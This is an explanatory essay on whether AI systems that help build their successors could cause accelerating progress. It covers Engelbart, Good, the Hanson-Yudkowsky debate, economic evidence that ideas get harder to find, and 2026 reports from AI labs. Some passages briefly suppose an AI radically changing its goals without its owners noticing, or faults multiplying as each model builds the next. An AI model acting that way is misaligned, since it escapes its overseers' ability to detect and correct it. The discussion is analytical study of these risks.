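# Recursive self-improvement through tools and infrastructure

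## How tools that build better tools could speed up AI progress

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help produce more capable successors, which are then better at the same work. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines. AI developers now do part of this in practice, using their own models to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next models. People disagree about how this will affect the pace of progress.

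Much of the argument concerns infrastructure, meaning the tools, software, hardware, methods and organisations that AI development relies on and that outlast a single project. A faster compiler, for example, remains available for the next project, so the people or AI systems on that project start with better tools. This process doesn't require an AI that modifies itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, describes recursive improvement as something that can happen across a whole research system of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing hardware.

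### The argument in steps

1. Intelligence makes tools. People, and now AI systems, build software, machines and methods to get their work done.
2. Tools raise what the same minds can do. An engineer with a good debugger fixes more faults than an equally clever engineer without one.
3. The stronger combination of mind and tool makes better tools than the earlier combination could.
4. Gains at one level of the work pass to the others. Cheaper chips allow more experiments, experiments lead to better models, and better models write better software for designing chips.
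5. Each round therefore starts from a higher point than the last, and if the gains are large enough, progress speeds up.

People have long used tools to build better tools. According to the entry on recursive self-improvement on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, passing on knowledge and infrastructure is self-improvement but isn't recursive, because people are born with the same brains as fifty thousand years ago. AI development differs because its tools, such as chips and training code, are used to produce the next model. An AI system that improves these tools therefore also improves the model that will do the next round of work.

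The argument depends mostly on the "if" in the last step. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers stated a premise that would remove this condition. His proportionality thesis holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (reprinted in the economist Tom Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Steps 1 to 4 do not establish that thesis. A tool may help a great deal once and hardly at all afterwards, and a new model may be much better at many things but only slightly better at designing models.

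### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. The network processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") when the network makes mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not tailored to a particular task.

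In post-training, developers make the base model useful by training it further on selected examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so no human has to judge it. Developers then connect the model to other software, including a scaffold, which gives it tools, memory and a way of working through long tasks.

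The last step is deployment, to customers or to the company's own staff. Internal deployment lets a new model help develop the next one. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them to the public.

All of these stages need computing power, or compute, which developers use in three ways. Training compute goes into the run that produces the final model. Experimental compute goes into the many runs that test research ideas. Inference compute goes into running finished models, whether to answer customers or to write code inside the company.

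*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs and 90% on experiments. Inference for research was probably a small share then. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the share itself, which may still have been modest.

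### One stack, from power stations to research

A level of abstraction is a layer of the system that builds AI, and each layer depends on the ones below it. Power and chips form the bottom layer. Power stations and grid connections limit how many chips can run, and chip designs determine how much each chip computes for a given amount of money and electricity. Improvements to this layer allow more training, more experiments and more copies of finished models, but they tend to arrive slowly because they require building factories and power lines.

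The software layer above the chips includes compilers and training code. A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions for a particular chip, and kernels are the short, heavily tuned routines that do most of the arithmetic. Improving this code has much the same effect as adding chips. For example, it could shorten a training run from ten weeks to eight and free the machines for other work. AI models can already do some of this work. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes AscendGYM, a software suite that tests how well models optimise code for Ascend chips. Clark comments that AI systems cannot build themselves until they can improve the software that trains and runs them.

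The next level is the model itself. A more capable model writes better code for the levels below it and can also produce training data for its successor. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says this is plausibly already happening.

The scaffold is quicker to change than the model because it needs no new training run. With a search tool, a file for its notes and a routine for checking its work, the same model may finish tasks that it used to leave half done. This is a simple example of step 2 of the argument.

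The research process is the top layer. Toner and colleagues distinguish the tasks of research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and allocate compute, from those of research engineers, who write and debug code, monitor runs and build datasets. Better research methods get more out of every layer below. For example, if a team can tell that an idea is bad after one day instead of a week, it can test up to seven times as many ideas with the same experimental compute.

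Gains at different levels can multiply. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. (Algorithmic efficiency doubles when reaching the same capability takes half the computation.) The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. An older forum essay, *Levels of AI Self-Improvement*, also relies on multiplication, arguing that returns shrink within each level but improvements could multiply between levels.

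Gains can multiply without forming a feedback loop, in which what a system produces today becomes an input to what it produces tomorrow. The three factors above would give 11.25 even if humans did all the work. Gains also don't always multiply. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose computing requirements add up. If each uses half the total computation, reducing one to zero only doubles overall efficiency, and further progress has to come from the other.

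### One-off gains, steady growth and acceleration

People who report that AI is speeding up AI research may mean a one-off gain, steady growth or accelerating growth. A one-off gain comes from a tool whose benefit runs out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, whose efficiency can at most double if they now run at 50%. Steady growth adds the same percentage in every round of improvement, and accelerating growth adds a larger percentage each time. In the table below, an imaginary index of AI capability starts at 100, and every column begins with the same 20% improvement.

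| Round | Gain shrinks | Gain stays the same | Gain grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20% → 120 | +20% → 120 | +20% → 120 |
| 2 | +10% → 132 | +20% → 144 | +30% → 156 |
| 3 | +5% → 139 | +20% → 173 | +40% → 218 |
| 4 | +2.5% → 142 | +20% → 207 | +50% → 328 |
| 5 | +1.25% → 144 | +20% → 249 | +60% → 524 |

Each gain in the shrinking column is half the one before, and the index never reaches 146. A tool that helped only once would leave it at 120. The columns are identical at the end of the first round, so a single measured speed-up, even a large one, is weak evidence about which of them describes AI development. Telling the columns apart takes several rounds, and real measurements are far noisier than these.

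The table also doesn't show where the effort comes from. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as growth that keeps speeding up even when human labour and computing power stay fixed. The recent growth in effective compute does not meet this definition. Without the yearly increase in hardware spending, Genewein and colleagues' figure of 11.25 falls to 4.5, and some of the remaining growth came from laboratories whose staff was growing two- to threefold a year.

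When outside inputs such as researchers and chips stay fixed, growth is steady only if the feedback is exactly strong enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Otherwise, growth slows to a halt or accelerates. The Alignment Forum quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", as concluding that AI progress "should either flatline or blow up". The economist Robin Hanson instead expected improvements to accumulate slowly. Growth can stay steady without this exact balance while companies keep adding researchers and chips, so the past decade's smooth progress is not evidence for either view.

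Rounds can also differ in length. If each round took less time than the one before, progress in the steady column would accelerate in calendar time, while progress in the shrinking column would only approach its ceiling sooner. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper on how to measure AI improvement, notes that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each further improvement takes more work, as long as more contributors work in parallel and share results so that they don't repeat each other's work.

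Acceleration may also be brief. The phrase "intelligence explosion" usually means a very rapid rise in capabilities driven by AI improving AI, but Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth in real, finite systems typically slows long before that and follows an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research.

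### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

In its loosest sense, "recursive self-improvement" covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Computers qualify, since engineers have long used them to design better computers. Cunningham and colleagues say the term could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity.

A narrower sense of recursive self-improvement covers AI that assists its developers. Clark calls this the "prosaic" version, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories, and contrasts it with a "maximalist" version in which an AI system can design its own successor autonomously. Marina Favaro and Clark use the maximalist sense in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). They report that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, but they write of recursive self-improvement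 that "we are not there yet". On the same evidence, someone using the prosaic sense could say that it has begun. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark put the chance of the maximalist version by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

Other writers define the term by its effect on growth and leave open who does the work. Roman Yampolskiy, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), required each new version of a program to be better at improving the next, which excluded programs that improved at a constant rate. *From Grind to Grasp* similarly requires each system to help build a successor that is more efficient at making improvements, either achieving a similar advance with less work or a larger one with the same resources. Two economists at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found the usage so mixed that they and their co-authors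 stopped using the term in a technical sense.

Whether AI research runs without humans does not by itself determine whether it accelerates. A laboratory with no human researchers could still follow the shrinking column if ideas became harder to find fast enough, and a laboratory full of people could follow the growing column if its AI tools improved quickly. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, therefore treats which part of a system improves and who drives the improvement as separate questions.

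### Three positions

Most participants in the debate accept that AI helps to build AI, but they disagree about what follows. One position is that this loop compounds. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI can do all AI research, software improvements alone could plausibly bring faster and faster progress with no new hardware. Another position is that each round gets harder, so progress stays gradual or levels off. At the workshop of Toner and colleagues, participants with strong views divided roughly between these two positions, and each camp could explain away evidence that favoured the other. A third position is that the pace depends on wisdom, meaning judgement about what to build, in what order and when to stop, and on the institutions that exercise it. Leaders of several AI companies leaned towards this position when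 they signed a statement, reprinted by Import AI, asking for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The dispute is about how much one gain in capability adds to the next, whether computing power, data or human work will run short, and whether AI progress as a whole is already speeding up. It is also about whether judgement and broad ability grow along with research skill, and whether rules or voluntary restraint could slow the loop.

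## The case that each round of tool-building strengthens the next

### Engelbart's plan for improving improvement

In October 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, completed a report for the US Air Force's research office on how computers could help people think. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) he gave his aim as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", so that the person could understand and solve the problem. In a shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he counted better understanding as a gain alongside quicker understanding.

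Engelbart started from the premise that people take in information through limited senses and affect the world through limited movements. They cope with complicated problems because they have four kinds of help: artefacts (physical objects, from pencils to computers), language (the concepts and symbols in which they frame a problem), methods (procedures for getting work done) and training in using all these. He treated the trained person and the aids as a single system, and thought engineers should try to improve all of it.

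Capabilities in this system form a hierarchy. Writing a memo depends on composing sentences, which depends on spelling and on forming letters or pressing keys. A change low in the hierarchy can therefore alter the levels above it. Engelbart imagined a writing machine that let its user cut and rearrange text, which hardly anyone could do in 1962 without retyping the page. Typing would go faster, but he expected a larger gain at the higher levels, because writers who could rearrange text easily would draft differently and try more complicated arguments. Changes at the higher levels could also affect the lower ones, when a new way of working gave people a use for a simple skill they had barely used.

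Engelbart recommended that the researchers first build tools for their own work, so that each result would help them get the next one. He called this bootstrapping. In later decades he divided the work of any organisation into three activities, labelled A, B and C. A carmaker's A activity is building cars, its B activity is improving the assembly line, and its C activity is finding better ways to improve assembly lines, such as a simulator that every redesign team can use. A gain in A raises output once, a gain in B raises it by more each year, and a gain in C makes B improve faster. Engelbart thought organisations neglected C, where he expected gains to compound.

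The scheme explains how a gain at one level can spread to others, but Engelbart had no figures for how much would spread. The scheme also left people, who take years to train, at the centre of the loop.

### Good's argument and its unstated premise

I. J. Good considered a loop that people could leave. He first gave talks on the subject in the same month as Engelbart's report, according to a note of Good's that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints, and he finished the text in May 1964. The argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is short enough to lay out in full:

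1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

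The first three steps are hard to dispute, because the machine would be a better designer by definition. But the explosion follows only if the gain from a better designer exceeds the added difficulty of the next design, a premise Good left unstated.

Suppose each machine is 50% better at design than the one before, and the first design takes 12 months. If each new design takes 30% more work than the last, the next two take 10.4 and 9 months. If each takes 70% more work, they take 13.6 and 15.4 months. The machines keep getting better in both cases, as Good said they would, but improvement speeds up only if design ability rises faster than difficulty.

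Chalmers's proportionality thesis was one attempt to supply the missing premise. Yudkowsky treated that premise as the central open question, which he called "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He meant how far investing in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms yields mental work that produces still better minds.

Good's argument also applies only once a machine surpasses people at everything, and Good thought that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. The argument does not cover the long period in which machines are better than people at some of the work and worse at the rest.

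### Yudkowsky on loops that change the thinker

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated self-improving AI in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for a sudden, very fast rise in an AI's abilities.) Yudkowsky proposed several mechanisms to explain why progress sometimes jumps when the effort behind it has hardly changed.

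A cascade is a chain in which one development makes a different one possible. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) uses farming as its main historical example. Settled farmers traded repeatedly, which led to records of debts and then to writing. Farming also produced surpluses that fed cities, where some people could spend their lives on a single subject. Yudkowsky guessed that human brains had advanced beyond those of chimpanzees in a similar way, with each change making the next more likely, though natural selection was no stronger than before. He admitted that predicting which developments will cascade seems very difficult.

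Yudkowsky calls a feedback loop a cycle. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The number k is the average number of new splits that each split causes. If k is 0.9994, one split leads to about 1,667 in all (1 divided by 0.0006) and the chain dies out. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until Fermi stopped it. The fifty-seventh layer was much like the fifty-sixth, but adding it made the pile large enough for k to exceed 1.

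Supporters of the argument still use this example. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a pile below the threshold as just "a warm pile of bricks". Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact. Neutrons repeat the same event, but a programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Each round needs a new idea, and nobody has a common unit for counting ideas. The reactor shows that a small change in feedback can have an enormous effect, but it gives no reason to think that AI research is near such a threshold.

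Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, and gave Newton's calculus as an example. Insights may cascade, but they do not cycle, because nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful.

Recursion, the mechanism on which Yudkowsky's case mostly rests, concerns where in the thinker an improvement lands. He divided the causes of human achievement into five levels:

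| Level | Human example |
|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Evolution, which shaped the brain |
| Cognitive | The brain's own algorithms, such as those for memory |
| Metaknowledge | Knowing how to do science |
| Knowledge | Knowing how much weight steel can bear |
| Object | Building a particular bridge |

Changes near the top of the table affect everything below. Human progress has taken place almost entirely in the bottom three rows, but an AI could connect the bottom row to the top. Designing a better way to store and retrieve memories is an ordinary programming problem, but an AI whose own memory uses the old method can install the new one and do all its later work, including its work on AI, with a better memory. Yudkowsky therefore put this loop in a different class from the invention of writing or science, which gave people better things to work with but left their brains the same.

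### Engineers who use chips and engineers who run on them

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) illustrates the distinction with the chip manufacturer Intel. Intel's engineers use computers to design faster computers, which one could call a feedback loop. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they had to use machines from ten years in the past or could use machines from ten years in the future. He guessed that the doubling time of computing power would change from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen with the older machines or seventeen with the newer ones, because computer speed was not what limited the engineers. A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on old hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together, at a small cost relative to its other expenses, but he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be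 harder.

He then imagined that the engineers were themselves software running on Intel's chips. Doubling the chips' speed would still take eighteen months of work, but after the first doubling the engineers would think twice as fast and finish the next eighteen months of work in nine calendar months. The doubling after that would take four and a half. Since 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … never exceeds 36 months, all the doublings would fit into three years.

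In Yudkowsky's notation, y is the amount of working time that the engineers have experienced and t is calendar time. If chip speed grows exponentially with experienced time, and experienced time passes at the speed of the chips, then (leaving out constants)

dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t).

This quantity becomes infinite at date C. Yudkowsky did not expect that to happen, because physics limits computation. He called the scenario unrealistic but used it to show the difference in strength between the two loops. He estimated that chips from six doublings ahead would hardly affect human engineers but would make the simulated engineers progress 64 times as fast in calendar time.

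A program that can change itself may still stop improving. Yudkowsky imagined a compiler that optimises its own code, becomes 20% faster, and uses the time saved to look for further improvements. Its total gain would go from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and never pass 25%, because each gain would be a fifth the size of the last, as in a chain reaction with a k of 0.2. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could revise both its rules of thumb and the rules for revising them. It became champion of a space-battle game without having played a human before, but its improvements soon stopped leading to others, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky thought this was because Eurisko lacked insight and searched too blindly.

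Yudkowsky's explanation is plausible, and it fits Good's unstated premise, since Eurisko was a poor designer facing a hard design problem. But it also makes the theory difficult to test, because Yudkowsky had no measure of how much insight a program needs. Whenever a loop failed, he could say afterward that the program had too little.

### Why Engelbart's tools did not run away

Hanson had opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He regarded loops of tools that aid other tools as a normal part of economic growth, and noted that most bursts of mutual improvement soon run out.

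The nearest real case Hanson knew was Engelbart's team, which built a working hypertext system. In 1968 the team showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, decades before most people used them. The team understood that computer tools could improve one another, and worked on that plan for years. Hanson suggested that if a small group could ever pull ahead of the world through better tools, this one should have had a chance. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

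Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a big community of builders and users. He doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He then asked why a small team of AI minds should succeed where UberTool would fail.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but he attributed this to a weak feedback loop. A word processor saves retyping, but the hard part of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which the brain still has to do. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of the work his tools could ease, an expected gain of 20% would really be 2%. The gain shrinks further when a small team relies on progress made by others. If a group produces only 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds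 up its overall progress by 0.5%.

By contrast, he argued, if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, the team would have improved the ability that limited its progress. Engelbart's real tools helped research somewhat, but too little to lead to many more tools.

Hanson objected, asking whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than one in the 1950s, particularly at making computer tools. He also asked why "recursive" should apply only to changes in mental architecture, when many past innovations had opened up new things for people to improve. Yudkowsky answered that computers help enormously with some tasks, such as difficult integrals, but that the relevant gain is the part that goes into making better tools, and that most office work contributes nothing to it.

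Another explanation is that most people didn't want to put in the effort to learn Engelbart's system. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, compared it to a violin, which most people don't want to learn. Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013) accepts this explanation for the mass market, where ease of use was essential but Engelbart was dismissive of it. The explanation is less convincing for his own team, whose members had learned to use the system.

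Engelbart's case counts against the simple version of the argument, in which any group that uses its tools to improve its tools will pull steadily ahead. It cannot settle the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because both explanations predict that Engelbart would fail. They differ over a system that could do the missing work itself. Such a system would remove the limit Yudkowsky identified, but it would meet Hanson's objection only if it could also generate the thousands of small insights or gather them from outside as quickly as its rivals did.

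### Population and technology over the long run

One team over a few years is a small sample, so proponents also point to human history. The work they cite most is *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), in which the economist Michael Kremer combined two old claims. The first is that more people have more ideas, which others can use at no extra cost, so technology should improve faster in a larger population. The second is that for most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer. Together they form a loop in which population growth speeds up technological progress, which then supports more people.

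The model predicts that the growth rate of the population is proportional to its size. If P is the population and c is a constant,

dP/dt = cP².

Under ordinary exponential growth, a population takes the same time to double whatever its size. Here, a population twice as large doubles in half the time, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, as Yudkowsky's did. Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate broadly rose with population until the 1960s. Common estimates put the world's population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC and 5 million in 5000 BC, a growth rate of less than 0.005% a year. In the 1960s, with more than three billion people, the rate was about 2%.

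Kremer's second test does not need precise figures for the distant past. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another. When Europeans reached the separated regions thousands of years later, the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. That is also their order by size. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. The match is striking, but there are only five cases, and the regions differed in crops, animals and climate as well as population.

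The main objection is that the early figures in the long data series are rough reconstructions, since nobody counted people in 10,000 BC. They show that growth is much faster now than in the Stone Age, but not whether it rose smoothly with population or jumped a few times, for instance with farming and industry, and stayed fairly steady in between. Hanson favours jumps and counts at most three in history. If he is right, a larger population did not by itself speed up growth between jumps, and the loop is much weaker evidence for what AI would do.

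Yudkowsky had doubts about the mechanism too. Farming may have multiplied the population a hundredfold, but he thought it unlikely that this produced a hundred times as much useful thinking, especially before people could share their ideas in writing. He gave more weight to specialists and written records.

The pattern also broke down as richer families chose to have fewer children. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, even though the population has kept rising, and better technology no longer led to more people. Proponents reply that AI could restore this link, since a company can spend its extra income on chips that run more AI researchers. That would make Kremer's loop relevant again. This depends on AI systems being able to take the place of human researchers, which the historical data cannot establish.

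### The position in 2026

Today's proponents usually specify which loop they mean. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software loop, in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind their successors, from a chip technology loop, in which AI systems do the research of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, so that the same number of factories can produce better chips. Both loops could run at once. The main difference from the 2008 debate is that AI companies can now point to work their own systems do.

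In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark accept something close to Hanson's view of how progress happens. They write that breakthrough ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly enlarge a system, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Hanson argued that a small group could not get ahead of everyone else because progress requires many small steps. Favaro and Clark draw the opposite conclusion, because Claude is good at these steps and can take a great many of them. They cite an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output per engineer between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though they say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

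They describe three possible futures. In one, the trend stalls. This could happen because progress follows an S-shaped curve, because more computing power and data don't produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Today's AI would still change the economy as more organisations adopted it. They consider a stall unlikely because every ability they can measure has kept rising along the same kind of curve. This is limited evidence, since an S-shaped curve also looks exponential until shortly before it bends.

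In another possible future, AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results. Companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks its evidence points to this future, but it has already found that human reviewers struggle to keep up with the new code when coding gets faster. Favaro and Clark nevertheless argue that acceleration would compound even if Claude never acquired good research judgement, because each person would direct far more work. This claim goes further than their evidence. If choosing directions makes up 5% of the total work and never gets faster, the whole process can become at most twenty times as fast, however much everything else speeds up.

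The remaining future is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. The pace would then depend on how much computing power was available and how quickly the systems found more efficient algorithms, while people would mainly oversee and check the work. Favaro and Clark raise a modern form of Good's condition that the machine be docile, warning that rare faults in a model's behaviour could multiply as each model built the next. They also expect much of ordinary life to keep its own pace, because even a more intelligent system could not learn in a week what a drug does over decades.

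Anthropic had not reached this stage when Favaro and Clark wrote. Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it was still far worse at choosing goals, in both engineering and research. Favaro and Clark identify this as the gap between current AI and a system that could design its own successor, and they say it is unclear whether today's training methods can close it.

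## The case that each round gets harder and progress stays gradual

*An AI Skeptic's Case for Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 forum post, accepts that self-improvement is inevitable in the short term and questions only whether it will lead to an intelligence explosion. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) takes a similar position in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Both doubt the premise that Good left unstated, because they think the next improvement usually gets harder at least as fast as the improvers get better.

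### Ideas get harder to find

The best measurements come from economics. In many models of long-run growth, the growth rate equals the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, which is the amount of growth each researcher produces. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated research productivity by dividing measured growth by research effort. To measure effort, they divided research and development spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. This gives an "effective" number of researchers, which also rises when a firm buys laboratory equipment instead of hiring.

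The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or roughly 35% growth a year. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by nearly 7% a year, halving about every ten years.

Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has dropped by almost half. Research productivity, meaning growth per unit of research effort, fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields, in medicine and within individual firms.

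Chips are the most relevant case here because chip design is itself a loop of tools building tools. Each generation of engineers worked with faster computers than the last, and measured output per researcher fell even though it already includes that help. Chip density still grew at a steady exponential rate over these decades because the industry kept adding people.

Naam expects the same of AI, and argues that developers may need help from better AI just to keep up the present pace, as chipmakers needed extra engineers. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from data on AI research. Noah Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that they found AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it has cost more than the one before.

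Some economists dispute the figures for the whole economy. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell instead. If firms with better ideas no longer win customers as easily, productivity growth falls even though researchers invent as much as ever. This objection doesn't apply to the Moore's law result, because transistor counts don't depend on sales.

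A more serious reply is that ideas do get harder to find, but all these researchers were human. Training an engineer takes two decades, whereas a company can make as many copies of an AI system as it has chips to run. In *What if we could automate invention?*, the economist Matt Clancy works through an example with very large steps, each a tenfold rise in the energy that civilisation uses. Each step needs twice as many inventors as the last. If the human population grows by 0.7% a year, the number of inventors doubles about once a century, so each step takes about a century. If robots do the inventing instead, and each step lets the economy build ten times as many of them, the workforce grows five times faster than the work, and each step takes a fifth as long as the one before. A step of 100 years is followed by steps of 20 years and 4 years, even though ideas get harder to find just as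 quickly as they did with human inventors.

The result depends on the two numbers Clancy chose. If each step allowed only 1.5 times as many robots, each step would take a third longer than the last. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, predicted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Even growth from 9,000 to 200,000 would exceed the 18-fold increase that chip research needed over four decades.

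The findings of Bloom and colleagues leave acceleration possible, but they show that a loop has to be strong to accelerate, because each round of progress is harder than the last. Forethought thinks a loop in AI software could be that strong. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself, though he adds that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

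### Why no single project pulls far ahead

Hanson's objection concerns where ideas come from, so it would hold even if they stayed easy to find. In his book *The Age of Em*, quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he describes an AI version of his imaginary company UberTool, in which a small team finds one big innovation in its AI system's architecture and pulls ahead.

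Hanson argued in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) that this would require a very unusual invention, because technologies rarely advance in very large jumps, rarely improve abilities across the board, and rarely stay secret within one project for long if they are powerful. An invention that did all three would be rarer still. He put the probability of the whole scenario, in which the AI also radically changes its goals without its owners noticing, at much less than one percent.

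In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson supported his view that progress comes mostly in small steps with studies of innovation and with citation counts, which he took to show that no academic field owes its progress to a few dominant papers. He applied this view to minds in his debate with Yudkowsky, where he expected an AI's power to come mainly from a huge stock of knowledge and specialised skills, and much less from a clever overall design. A project that kept to itself would have to recreate that stock on its own, like a country that refuses to trade.

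Hanson's kind of gradual progress could still be fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical post, quotes his expectation that AI could move the whole economy to a much faster rate of growth over about a decade. Another such shift might follow within a year or two. He bases this on the earlier transitions to farming and industry, and the post objects that a trend in past transitions is no reason to expect the next one to follow it. The objection is fair because there are so few cases. But the forecast still clarifies Hanson's position, which is that no single project would leave the others behind.

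Because AI workers can be copied, a company could run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers. They could produce far more small insights than Engelbart's team did, and the company could keep much of what they learned to itself. Large groups of people also combine their abilities poorly. Yudkowsky's example is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves in an online forum with help from four chess masters. But chess may overstate what one person can do alone, because a single brain can hold everything a player needs to know, and Kasparov had learned from generations of other players.

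Copies of one model may also be worth less than the same number of people. They share blind spots, so the thousandth copy may find little that the first hundred missed. Smith reports that Naam makes a related argument in a second post, that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. Rival companies can also run copies.

Hanson's forecasts about timing have held up poorly. In the AI Impacts conversation, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away and saw little difference between the current boom and earlier ones. But his view of how innovation spreads doesn't depend on those dates, and no company has yet left its rivals far behind.

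### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. In his summary, he attributes the idea of an intelligence explosion to "a profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of how self-improving systems behave. He later co-founded the ARC Prize, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests for AI.

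In the essay, Chollet argues that intelligence depends on more than the brain. He suggests that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, because it is born prepared to use hands and a mouth. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. Even today, people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. Most of what we call human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions, and no individual could build an AI without them. Chollet concludes that a superhuman AI could not build a better one by itself either, and that civilisation as a whole would do it, as before.

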